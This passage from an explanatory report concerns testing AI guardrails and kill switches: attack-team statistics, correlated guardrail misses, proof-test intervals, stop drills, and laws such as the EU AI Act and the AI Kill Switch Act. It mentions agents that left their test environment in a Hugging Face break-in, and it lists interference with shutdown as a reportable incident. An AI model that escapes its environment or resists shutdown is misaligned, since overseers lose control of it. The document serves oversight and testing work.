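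A team's failure to break a system can still be strong evidence that the system is strong, if the team is good at telling weak systems from strong ones. Suppose a team breaks 90% of weak systems and 10% of strong ones. If it fails to break a system, the odds that the system is weak fall by a factor of nine. If the team instead breaks 85% of strong systems, its failure reduces those odds by only a third. These rates are hypothetical, but a tester can estimate real ones by having the same team attack one copy of the system with a guardrail known to be weak and another with a guardrail known to be strong. Without such a comparison, the tester can't tell whether the team failed because the system was strong or because the team was poor.

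The claim also depends on whether attackers keep their progress after a failure. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider a harmful task with four steps, each of which an AI agent has failed in all ten of its tests. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, it could make 185 attempts before its chance of finishing the whole task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence, but only 10 if it keeps the steps it has completed. Both figures assume that each step is no easier in real use than it was in the test, which the test can't confirm. The retailer could make attacks harder by sending a customer who fails an identity check back to the beginning.

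### Guardrails that miss the same things

Two guardrails that each miss 10% of violations together miss 1%, but only if their misses are independent. If a fifth of each one's misses have a shared cause, such as Spanish text that neither handles well, both miss the same 2% of violations. Each misses another 8% independently, and those misses overlap on 8% × 8%, or 0.64%, of violations, so the pair misses about 2.6% in total.

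If each guardrail in a pair misses a share *m* and a fraction β of those misses is shared, the pair misses β*m* + [(1 − β)*m*]². Shared misses make up a larger proportion of the pair's misses as the guardrails improve. If each guardrail misses 1%, the pair misses 0.01% when the misses are independent but 0.21% when a fifth of them are shared. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, find a similar effect in industrial equipment. In a group of three components where two must work, shared causes account for 10% of each component's failures but about 87% of the group's.

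To measure the overlap, testers run both guardrails on the same violations and count how many both miss. With 1,000 violations, the results might look like this.

| | Guardrail B catches | Guardrail B misses |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrail A catches | 826 | 74 |
| Guardrail A misses | 74 | 26 |

Guardrail B misses 10% of all violations but 26 of the roughly 100 that A misses. If the two guardrails were independent, about 10 violations would get past both. The 95% interval for the observed 26 is roughly 17 to 38, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. In a test with only 100 violations in total, the testers would expect one shared miss if the guardrails were independent and two or three if they were not, a difference too small to detect.

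Young flagged the prompts that at least seven of the ten guardrails got wrong, which is a good way to find shared weaknesses. Any measured overlap probably understates the overlap under determined attack, because attackers look for messages that get past every control. Controls that work differently from one another help most. The refund tool's price check doesn't read the customer's message, so wording that fools a classifier has no effect on it.

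### Controls that break unnoticed

A control that worked in its last test may have broken since. Factories and chemical plants check for such hidden failures with regular proof tests. IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, includes a simple way to work out how often to run them.

Suppose a control breaks unnoticed at rate *r*, and the operator tests it every *T* and repairs any fault at once. The chance that the control is broken rises roughly linearly from 0 just after a test to about *rT* just before the next one, so on average it is broken about *rT*/2 of the time. At one break a year, that is 4.2% with monthly tests, 1% with weekly tests and 0.14% with daily tests. The approximation is good only when *rT* is small. With yearly tests it gives 50%, while the exact figure is 37%.

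If the retailer doesn't know how often its kill switch breaks, it can use the rule for clean results to set an upper limit. A year of daily tests with no faults gives a 95% upper limit of about three breaks a year. At that rate, with daily tests, the switch would be broken at most 0.4% of the time.

The formula also assumes that the test can find every fault. *Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, describes a shut-off valve that engineers can test fully only every four years. With full tests alone, the valve is unavailable 3.2% of the time on average. Adding a partial test every three months reduces this to 1.5%, but even constant partial testing could not bring it below 1.4%, because the partial test can't find some faults. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* notes that some parts can't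 be tested without destroying them or endangering workers.

For the retailer's kill switch, a daily program could revoke a spare payment key and confirm that the bank rejects it. Suppose the program finds half of all faults, and only a monthly drill with staff finds the rest, such as an alert that goes to the wrong person. If the switch breaks once a year on average, it would be broken about 2.2% of the time. Running the staff drill twice as often would nearly halve that figure, but running the program every hour would barely change it.

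### Faults that do not fit the formula

*Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd*, a chapter on applying IEC 61508 to software, distinguishes software that is unavailable from software that runs but gives a wrong answer. Only the chance that software is unavailable grows between tests. A guardrail that misses 15% of violations while running will miss the same share an hour after a test as a month after. If it is also down 4.2% of the time and fails open, it misses about 18.5% overall. Daily tests would reduce this to 15.1%, but getting below 15% would require a better guardrail.

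Several other faults in AI systems break the formula's assumptions.

| Fault | Why the formula does not fit | What to do instead |
|---|---|---|
| A faulty software release | Breaks cluster around changes and do not come at a steady rate | Test after every change |
| A new kind of attack | The control is intact and passes its old test | Add new adversarial cases |
| Failure under heavy load | A test at a quiet time passes | Test with busy-day traffic |
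| A provider's unannounced update | Behaviour changes without a clear break | Compare verdicts on a fixed set of cases every day |

The formula also works only for controls that operators seldom need. HSE advises that the number of real demands expected between tests should be far below one. A kill switch that the retailer needs twice a year meets this condition if it is tested monthly. The retailer's input guardrail receives 200 violations a week, or one every 50 minutes, so if it failed, even a daily test would often detect the failure only after dozens of violations had got through. Sending a trigger message every five minutes would be frequent enough and would cost very little.

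### Changes that void earlier results

A test result describes the system as it was when the test ran. The table lists what the retailer should rerun after each kind of change.

| Change | Doing the task | Blocking | Failing and stopping safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| New main model | All ordinary requests, with new human labels to check the judge | Violations the new model would act on, and new attack campaigns | Every fault and stop drill, and genuine and forged stop requests |
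| New system prompt | All ordinary requests | Violations sent through the whole system | Stop requests and one full stop |
| New refund policy | Requests the policy affects, with revised answers | Relabelled cases for the guardrails and the judge | Any limit or handover the policy changes |
| New or changed tool | Requests that use the tool | Triggers in the tool's inputs and results | Lost confirmations, key revocation and a full stop |
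| New provider version | All ordinary requests | Triggers on every route, a simulated outage and the full guardrail test | The switch to the fallback, and a full stop |
| New threshold | A sample of ordinary requests | Both error rates, recalculated from saved scores | The staff queue at the new rate of blocks |

A threshold change takes the least work to retest if the retailer saved the guardrail's scores as well as its verdicts. A new main model takes the most, because it affects which requests get past the model, the judge's error rates and the agent's response to a stop. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, the mix of failures changed with the temperature, so the retailer should retest after a temperature change as it would after a prompt change.

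Providers sometimes change a model or filter without telling customers. The retailer can choose fixed model versions where the provider offers them, and send the same 100 saved cases every day. If an update changes 5% of verdicts, the chance that at least one of the 100 will differ is above 99%. Some verdicts vary even without an update, so the retailer should first measure how many change on a normal day.

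### A schedule and release rule for the refund agent

| When | Doing the task | Blocking | Failing and stopping safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every five minutes | | A trigger message on each live route, from a test account | |
| Every day | The judge grades a sample of conversations | Verdicts on 100 saved cases, compared with the day before | A spare payment key, revoked and then tried |
| Every month | Staff label conversations to check the judge | New cases from complaints and frauds | An unannounced stop drill with staff |
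| Every quarter | New ordinary requests replace old ones | Three separate attack campaigns | A busy afternoon's traffic on the fallback |
| Every major release | 1,000 ordinary requests | 400 violations, 2,000 acceptable messages and 300 worst cases | Every listed fault, and 60 stops in a busy test copy |

Smaller changes need only the tests listed in the table of changes. A major release must pass each of the three regimes separately, for the reasons given earlier against averaging their results.

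| Regime | The release passes only if |
|---|---|
| Doing the task | The agent handles at least 95% of the ordinary requests correctly, after allowing for the judge's errors |
| Blocking | The input guardrail catches at least 320 of the 400 violations and blocks at most 20 of the 2,000 acceptable messages, and none of the 300 worst cases leads to a wrongful payment |
| Failing and stopping safely | Every fault and all 60 stops end in the safe state within the time limit |

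The retailer doesn't release a version if the overnight batch keeps making payments after any one of the 60 stops, even if that version handles 98% of requests correctly and passes every blocking test. Engineers have to repair the fault and run all 60 stops again, rather than repeat the failed one until it works.

These limits leave room for chance. A guardrail that catches 85% of violations and wrongly blocks 0.5% of acceptable messages will meet both limits more than 99% of the time. The rule for the worst cases is much stricter. If one in 1,000 of them leads to a wrongful payment on average, the release fails about 26% of the time. The list should therefore contain cases that ordinary code can stop every time, such as a refund above the purchase price.

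Sixty stop tests without a failure support the claim that the failure rate is at most about 5%, but only if the tests differ from one another. Testers should vary the time of the stop, the number of open refunds and the process that hangs. The monthly staff drills are too few to show much about how reliably people respond. Even 12 drills in a year without a failure leave an upper limit of 22% on the staff failure rate, which is one reason to add planted alarms.

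### What the testing costs

Staff time usually costs more than computing. If a test conversation costs five cents, 60 stops with 200 conversations per stop cost $600 in total. A monthly drill that takes six people two hours at $30 an hour costs $360 each time, or $4,320 a year.

The proof-test formula can show whether that is worthwhile. Suppose the retailer needs its kill switch twice a year and loses an extra $100,000 each time the switch fails. Faults that only the staff drill can find occur once every two years. With monthly drills, such faults leave the switch broken 2.1% of the time, for an expected loss of about $4,200 a year. Quarterly drills would save $2,880 in staff time but add about $8,300 in expected losses from failed stops.

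If each drill costs *c*, the operator needs the control *D* times a year and each failure costs *L*, the interval between drills that minimizes total cost is √(2*c*/(*DLr*)) years. With these figures, it is 31 days. If a failure could kill someone, the operator needs to choose an interval that meets a fixed maximum failure rate instead, as when setting a guardrail's threshold.

### Drills in live service

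A test copy can differ from the live system. For example, the copy might have the right payment key while the live switch has an old one. Only a live test finds such a fault, but live tests can interrupt customers, hide a real alarm among test alarms, or leave a control switched off afterwards.

Tests can also reduce protection while they run. To account for this, Lundteigen and Rausand divide the length of the test by the interval between tests and add the result to the share of time the control is unavailable. If a kill switch breaks once a year and each test takes it out of service for ten minutes, it is unavailable about 0.8% of the time with daily tests, about 0.6% with tests every two days, and nearly 17% with hourly tests. The spare-key test avoids this problem because the real switch stays in service.

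A test that damages the control is worse, because the damage can last until the next test. If one test in a hundred leaves the switch disconnected, this fault alone makes it unavailable 1% of the time, however often the tests run. Control Global's *How to develop SIF proof tests* lists steps that reduce these risks in industry, including permits, notices to the people affected and a procedure for returning the system to service. The retailer should end each test by confirming that the switch is connected again. It should also test its controls at different times, so that the refund limit is working while the input guardrail is under test.

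Once the full stop has passed in the test copy, the retailer could try it in the live system once a year, at a quiet hour. If 20 conversations are open and each handover costs $2 in staff time, the interruption costs about $40. That is a small price for finding an old key, as long as enough staff are on duty to take over and someone is ready to restore the service.

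## What do laws and standards require to be tested?

Most AI laws don't require anyone to be able to stop a running system, and those that do rarely require anyone to test that ability. A rule can require an operator to have a control, to test it, or to show the results to someone else. For the retailer's kill switch, these requirements would mean letting the duty manager revoke the payment key, running the stop drill, and giving the drill's records to a regulator or auditor. If a rule requires only the switch, a company whose switch broke a year ago can believe that it complies.

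### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act puts its main duties on providers of high-risk systems, such as those used for hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure. Article 14(4)(e) requires the provider to give the people overseeing such a system a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. The retailer's refund agent is probably not high-risk, but it probably would be if the retailer also used it to decide which customers may buy on credit.

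No article deals specifically with testing the stop button. But Article 9 requires providers to test a high-risk system against preset measures and thresholds before it goes on the market, and to ensure that it meets the Act's requirements for such systems. Article 14 is one of those requirements. Read together, the two articles suggest that a provider would find it hard to show compliance if it had never tried its stop button. Perez points out, however, that the Act neither defines a safe state nor explains how to reach one. A provider's test before sale can't find faults in the customer's own setup, such as an old payment key. Article 9 treats risk management as a continuing process, but it sets no interval for repeating a stop test.

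The Act is less strict about fallbacks. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be resilient to errors and faults. Providers may achieve this through redundancy, which may include backup or fail-safe plans, but the article does not require a fallback.

Providers must compile technical documentation that covers their testing and oversight measures, and give it to an authority that makes a reasoned request. If the documentation is missing, the authority can have the system recalled. Deployers, the businesses that use the system, have no right to see the provider's test procedures, though Perez proposes giving them one. Without that right, a bank that buys a credit-scoring system has to negotiate with the provider for proof that the system's stop button works.

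These requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus of 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

### Voluntary standards

MANAGE 2.4, an item in the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, calls for mechanisms to supersede, disengage or deactivate AI systems whose results are inconsistent with their intended use. It calls for these mechanisms to be "in place and applied", which is slightly more than just having them, but it sets no test schedule and requires no outside review.

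ISO/IEC TS 8200, an international technical specification on the controllability of AI systems, is closer to a testing guide. It covers how operators observe a system's state, how control passes from the system to a person, what resources the transfer takes, and how to verify that it works. The retailer could use it to plan a drill, but it is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

Microsoft's internal Responsible AI Standard, which Perez discusses, requires developers to describe how to roll back a system or turn off its features, and how long each change takes to reach every endpoint. This requirement is unusually practical, but developers could meet it with an estimate, which could be as wrong as the screen in the retailer's drill. A better rule would require them to report the time measured in their most recent drill.

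### Forty instruments, seven binding stops

Perez, whose incident data showed that harmful AI systems are rarely stopped, also surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI. Only seven contain a binding requirement for stopping an AI system.

| Instrument | What has to stop | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A high-risk system in use, or an AI product on the market | The overseer, deployer or provider, and authorities for products on the market |
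| Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | A system that threatens imminent harm to life or body | The head of any central government agency |
| Korea's Framework Act on AI | A violation of the Act's safety duties | The science minister, after an investigation |
| Vietnam's Law on AI | A system involved in a serious incident | The developer or provider, or a state agency |
| China's 2023 generative AI measures | Illegal content, or the whole service in serious cases | The provider for content, regulators for the service |
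| China's 2026 measures on human-like AI | A service with a major security threat, or one whose provider refuses to correct violations | The provider for threats, regulators for violations |
| California's AI Transparency Act | Use of a system whose licensee has disabled its required content labels | The provider, within 96 hours of finding out |

Only the EU Act, the older Korean Act and the Vietnamese law cover stopping an AI system in operation. The others cover stopping a service, a use or a violation. Perez's count of seven is also generous because it includes orders to end a violation if obeying them might mean withdrawing a system. Perez doesn't claim that the survey is exhaustive, and it leaves out ISO/IEC TS 8200 and SB 315, an Illinois law on audits.

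None of the seven sets of stopping provisions in Perez's survey requires a drill, as the survey quotes or summarises them, though Perez did not set out to look for testing duties. The EU AI Act does impose a duty to test, but in Article 9, which is separate from its stopping provisions.

Perez finds other gaps. An agent can be stopped at several points, including the model, its connections to tools, the servers, the processors and the power supply, and different companies often control them. No instrument provides for stopping an agent at several points together. With the refund agent, the provider could stop the model while the retailer's overnight batch kept paying refunds. Under the EU Act, each party has to notify others about a risk or a recall, but none has to confirm that the system has stopped. No instrument specifies who may restart a system or on what evidence. Only China's 2026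 measures require the provider to keep records when it stops a service.

The decision to stop a system also often rests with the company that would lose business by stopping it. The EU AI Act requires a deployer to suspend a high-risk system if the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed. But the deployer may know little about the system beyond what the provider has told it. An outside tester could supply some of the evidence the deployer lacks.

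### The AI Kill Switch Act

In July 2026 Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill that would let the US government order that a running AI system be stopped. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to companies that offer an AI system to others, for example through a programming interface, if developing the system took more than $100 million worth of computing and the company earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The bill would not cover the retailer, but it might cover the provider of the retailer's main model.

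The Secretary of Homeland Security would have 90 days after enactment to issue rules requiring these companies to maintain four abilities:

- to stop a model from producing output
- to end users' access
- to suspend a particular account or pattern of use
- to shut the system down.

Companies would also have to report certain incidents within 15 days of learning about them. These include interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, a loss of control, and unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. After such an incident, the Secretary could order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown. The company would have to preserve the model and its operating records and confirm that it had complied. The department would then verify compliance through an audit, inspection or similar review. Penalties could reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a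 day for violating the emergency provisions.

The bill does not expressly require companies to test the switch. The Secretary's rules might, since a company can hardly claim to maintain a shutdown ability that it never checks. The department would also have to publish voluntary standards for shutting systems down. But the bill itself guarantees a check of a shutdown only after an emergency order.

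One clause could even weaken the incentive to test, because a technical defect that breaks the rules doesn't count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. Suppose a shutdown command stops working in March and the company first tries it in November, when the government orders a shutdown. Read literally, the clause would excuse the company if it repaired the command within 30 days, just as if it had found the fault in a routine drill. The Secretary or a court might read the clause more narrowly. A simple amendment would limit the 30-day allowance to defects that the company finds and reports through its own testing.

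The bill also excludes incidents that happen during structured testing. Companies can therefore run realistic drills without reporting every failure as an emergency, but the government may never learn that a switch failed. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) asks whether the bill would have covered the Hugging Face break-in, which began in an internal OpenAI test and involved an unreleased model. This is unclear because the bill defines red-teaming, one kind of exempt testing, as taking place in a controlled environment, and the agents had left theirs.

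In late November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted it passed before the current Congress ended on January 3. The Senate had a separate proposal, but Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported in September that none of the Senate's AI bills had a timetable for a vote. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects Lieu to keep pressing for his bill but warns that divided government makes the timing of any AI law uncertain.

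### Trading firms and chemical plants

Some older safety rules require tests as well as safety devices. The EU's Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on every trading venue they use. Each year, the firms must also assess their systems and controls and write a validation report, which senior management must approve.

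The yearly assessment includes a stress test of the trading systems and their controls, including the kill functionality. The firm has to test with at least twice the highest message volume of the past six months. If the retailer's busiest hour in that time had 300 conversations, the equivalent test would have at least 600 in an hour. Most of the evidence stays inside the firm. Its risk managers write the report and its internal auditors, if it has any, review it, though regulators can ask for details of the tests.

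Chemical plants have a similar duty. The US workplace safety agency's rules on hazardous processes require written procedures for an emergency shutdown and qualified operators to carry it out. Employers must inspect and test emergency shutdown systems at intervals based on good engineering practice and the manufacturer's recommendations, and more often if experience shows a need. They must record the date, the tester's name, the equipment, the method and the result of each test. At least every three years, they must also certify that they have checked their compliance with the rules.

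| Rule | Duty to have a stop | Duty to test it | Duty to show the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | A stop that ends in a safe state | Implied, before sale | Documentation for authorities on request |
| NIST's MANAGE 2.4 | Recommended | Not specified | None |
| AI Kill Switch Act, as introduced | Four abilities, including full shutdown | None stated | Incident reports, and a review after an emergency order |
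| EU trading rules | Immediate cancellation of orders | Every year, under heavy load | Validation report, open to regulators |
| US chemical plant rules | Shutdown procedures and qualified operators | At regular intervals | A record of each test, and a compliance check every three years |

The comparison is closest for enforced stops. Revoking a payment key is like closing a valve because the result is easy to define and a test can show whether it happened. The comparison is less useful for guardrails and cooperative stops, whose results can change without anything breaking. A yearly test would also be far too infrequent for software that changes every week.

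Testing rules also don't guarantee good tests. Britain already regulated major industrial hazards when the Buncefield depot exploded, and the tank's independent switch still didn't work. But a regulator that can demand test records might find such a fault before an accident. If the evidence shows that a site's safety measures are seriously deficient, European law on major hazards requires authorities to prohibit the site from operating.

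### Should drills and outside testers be mandatory?

The economic case for mandatory drills is that operators don't bear the full cost of a failed stop. If customers bore three-quarters of the loss from each failed stop and the retailer counted only its own share, its cheapest interval between staff drills would double from the 31 days calculated earlier to 62. A legal minimum frequency for drills would correct for this, much as safety rules for industrial plants protect people who live nearby.

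The case for outside testers is that a company may not test itself hard enough. Perez notes that AI developers design the tests, interpret the results and influence what outsiders can examine, while having a strong interest in keeping their systems running. An outsider could choose when to run a drill and which fault to inject. In June, OpenAI's staff accepted a familiar explanation for an alarm, which an outsider would have no reason to do.

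Several laws and proposals now provide for outside review of AI systems, but few mention halting a system. Illinois's SB 315 requires independent audits from 2028. Connecticut will let its consumer protection agency approve up to five verification organisations in a pilot from 2027 to 2030, but participation is voluntary. The White House Accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 recommends an external auditor but doesn't address halting a system. Auditors who aren't told to examine a kill switch may well review the company's policies without asking for the switch to be tested.

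The FRONTIER Act, another House bill from July 2026, could change these arrangements. It would let the Commerce Department license independent organisations to assess AI companies, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). As introduced, it would also bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers in areas including third-party audits, which could threaten rules like Illinois's. Broadband Breakfast reports that Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, outlined a version in November that would preserve more protective state laws.

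A drill costs about the same whether an agent pays ten refunds a day or ten thousand, so requiring drills of every operator would burden small ones most. The AI Kill Switch Act avoids this with its high thresholds. Plant and trading rules also apply only to particular activities. A requirement to run drills could depend on how much harm an agent might do before anyone stopped it, which would exempt a small shop whose refund tool has a low daily cap.

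A badly planned shutdown drill can also cause damage. California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. This risk is a good reason to plan drills carefully, but it doesn't justify leaving the shutdown control untested.

Detailed reports on safeguards could help attackers. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware, later named Triton, designed to reprogram the controllers that bring the plant to a safe state. They discovered it only because it accidentally shut the plant down. But test records can stay confidential. The AI Kill Switch Act would exempt companies' nonpublic submissions from freedom-of-information laws, and a regulator could publish how many companies passed a drill without explaining how their switches work.

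In MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, Representative Josh Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews of powerful models before release, including reviews of whether a model could help someone build a weapon. Someone running a stop drill to check whether refunds end after a stop order needs the payment records, not a security clearance. Capacity is a more serious problem for these drills, because a shortage of skilled testers could leave companies paying for superficial audits.

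Staff who know the date of a yearly drill may prepare for the drill instead of the emergency. The evidence is also weak, because even after ten years without a failure, the upper limit on the kill switch's failure rate would be 26%. This is the strongest objection to requiring only one drill a year, although such a drill can still find an old key or a forgotten batch job.

A better rule would require operators to run automatic tests after every change, keep the results, and let an outsider occasionally order a drill without notice. It should specify the required result, for example that no payment leaves the account more than two minutes after the order, and let the operator choose the method. Operators should be penalized for hiding a fault or failing to repair it, but not for a fault that a drill finds and they repair, because otherwise they will have a reason to run easy drills.
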